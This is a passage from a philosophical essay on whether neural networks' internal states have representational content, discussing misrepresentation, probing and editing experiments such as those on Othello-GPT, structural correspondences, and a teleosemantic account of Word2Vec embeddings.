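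The difference is measurable. When the light reveals patches, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7, for the cautious prediction and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, for the confident one. Two networks with the same weights always make the same predictions, so they are always equally mistaken. The reader also wanted a standard that covers errors with no bearing on survival, such as taking a comet for a star. (Teleosemanticists can cover these if learning also creates functions.)

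The proposal fits Mendelovici's example of heaviness, where false expectations about the Moon are the evidence that the experience misrepresents. Researchers could look for similar evidence in networks. If a program uses the classifier's "dog" state to write captions, and its captions for wolves mention owners and collars, that is some reason to think the state misrepresents wolves as dogs. But the classifier predicts only a label on its own. People would label the altered Labrador "dog", so "goose" is a bad prediction. If people always call wolves dogs, however, "dog" is a good prediction for a wolf.

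Another problem is that predictions themselves have content. The cow refutes the observer only if the observer predicted brown fur, and the proposal does not explain what makes something a prediction of brown fur. The same problem arises for language models. Their outputs are probabilities for tokens and can be scored against the next token, but a list of numbers is a prediction about tokens only because the training, or the program that runs the model, uses it as one. If the same network formed by chance and was never connected to any text, its outputs would predict nothing. A model can also predict text well by repeating a falsehood that most writers share.

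Another reader suggested that the "horse" state malfunctions when it responds to the cow if later selection or correction will remove that response, for example because a friend points out that the animal has horns. By this standard, the classifier's answer "goose" is an error if engineers will later train it to stop giving that answer. But it is hard to believe that the same answer would not be an error if the company went bankrupt before retraining it.

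### Reading and editing a network's states

Experiments can show much about what a network's states do. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things researchers may mean when they call a state a representation: that it carries information about something, that the information is relevant to a goal and in a format other parts of the system can use, and that those parts actually use it. For example, signals from the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can use that information.

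When people first put on glasses that swap left and right, they reach for things on the wrong side. Each position still produces its own visual state, so the states carry as much information about position as before. Baker and colleagues point out that a theory based only on information therefore cannot explain the mistake as the result of misrepresentation.

Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for saying that part of a language model represents a property: information, use and misrepresentation. For example, a layer might represent whether the subject of a sentence is plural. To test the first criterion, researchers train a probe to detect this property from the layer's activity. For the second, they erase the information and check whether the model gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are". For the third, they give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and alter the activity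 until the probe reads "singular". If "is" then becomes more likely than "are", the model is using the false state just as it would use a true one.

In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board state but left the transcript of moves as it was. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so changing one disc can change which moves are legal. The network's moves fitted the altered board even for positions that no legal game could reach, so it was not simply recalling games from its training.

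Goldstein and Levinstein take Othello-playing models as evidence that language models do more than predict the next word. The experiments on these models, in which researchers edited the internal state, seem to satisfy Harding's criteria. If the state represents the board, the edits made it false. But the moves so far completely determine the board, so the state might instead represent a complicated fact about the transcript. The two contents were true together throughout training, and the edits made both false. A chance duplicate of Othello-GPT, with no training history, would respond to the edits in the same way.

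*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* develops a related test for cases where relations among a model's states mirror relations among things. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active only in particular places, and the connections between them mirror which places are close together. In several models of route planning, the rat uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal. On this approach, the match gives the cells content only if using it explains the rat's success, so that a poorer match would mean worse navigation.

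Language models show similar matches. In one study of three models, colour words produced states that differed from one another in roughly the way the colours do. But this could be a by-product of words for similar colours occurring in similar sentences, which may be all the models are using. Researchers could distort the pattern by different amounts and measure whether answers about colours get worse in proportion. They would also need questions for which the look of a colour and the usual contexts of its name suggest different answers.

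### Content from a training algorithm

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026) develops a teleosemantic theory for one algorithm. A *word embedding* is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a language model. The algorithm is Word2Vec, from 2013, according to Umeå University's announcement of a talk of the same title from the same project. Word2Vec has no attention heads or fine-tuning, which makes it a simple place to start.

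One version of Word2Vec learns by filling gaps. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, gives the example "I just took my __ to the vet", where both "cat" and "dog" fit. The program averages the embeddings of the surrounding words to get a list h. Every candidate word w has a second list, u_w, and the program gives w the probability

p(w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ exp(u_v · h), summing over all words v.

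The product u_w · h is large when the two lists match. If the product is 4 for "dog", 3.9 for "cat" and 0 for "carburettor", then "dog" is about 1.1 times as likely as "cat" and 55 times as likely as "carburettor". Training adjusts the lists to make the missing word more likely, so words that fill the same gaps end up with similar lists.

Mallory uses a theory like Millikan's, which starts with the consumer, the part of a system that uses a representation. Here the consumer is presumably the step that turns embeddings into predictions. In training, that step succeeded when the embeddings matched the way words occur together, regardless of whether anyone's dog was actually ill. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. They are also what Millikan calls *pushmi-pullyu* representations, which both describe and direct. For example, a beaver's slap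 on the water reports danger and directs other beavers to safety.

The account also covers the well-known embedding arithmetic in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding for "queen". According to Mallory, transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. The step from "king" to "queen" would then correspond to a change of context, for instance from sentences with "his crown" to ones with "her crown".

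On this account, an embedding of "dog" can be wrong only about where the word occurs, not about dogs. Suppose "okapi" appears twice in the training text, both times in a story about a vet, so its embedding resembles those of pets. The embedding is accurate about the training text but misleading about English. The algorithm determines that the embedding's content concerns words, but it does not obviously determine whether that content is about the training text or English in general.

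*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a similar conclusion about the features of much larger models before fine-tuning. Othello-GPT is a reason for caution about this conclusion, because its states are easier to describe as a board than as a record of which moves tend to occur together. A larger network can have intermediate states that are useful because of how they combine, while Word2Vec can have very few of these.

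### What experiments can decide

| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Does a state carry information about a property, and do later layers use it? | Probes and edits can decide this. |
| Did the state's response to that property lower the loss in training? | Researchers can switch the state off in saved copies of the network and measure the loss. |
| Does the state cause further mistakes, such as captions that give wolves owners? | The outputs of the connected program can decide this. |
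| Did training favour naming the animal or matching the label? | Records of how engineers checked the labels help, but a theory has to say how far back the explanation goes. |
| Can networks with identical weights differ in content? | No test of the networks can decide this. |
| Is content about the world only a gloss? | Experiments can show how well explanations do without it, but not whether a useful gloss is more than a gloss. |

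Experiments can make a philosophical position more or less plausible without settling it. If researchers could predict which attacks transfer from gradients and the statistics of photographs alone, Facchin would lose his main example. If they also had to sort the patterns by the animals that cause them, Egan's view would be harder to defend. Neither result would affect the dispute over the random network, because that network behaves exactly as the trained one does.
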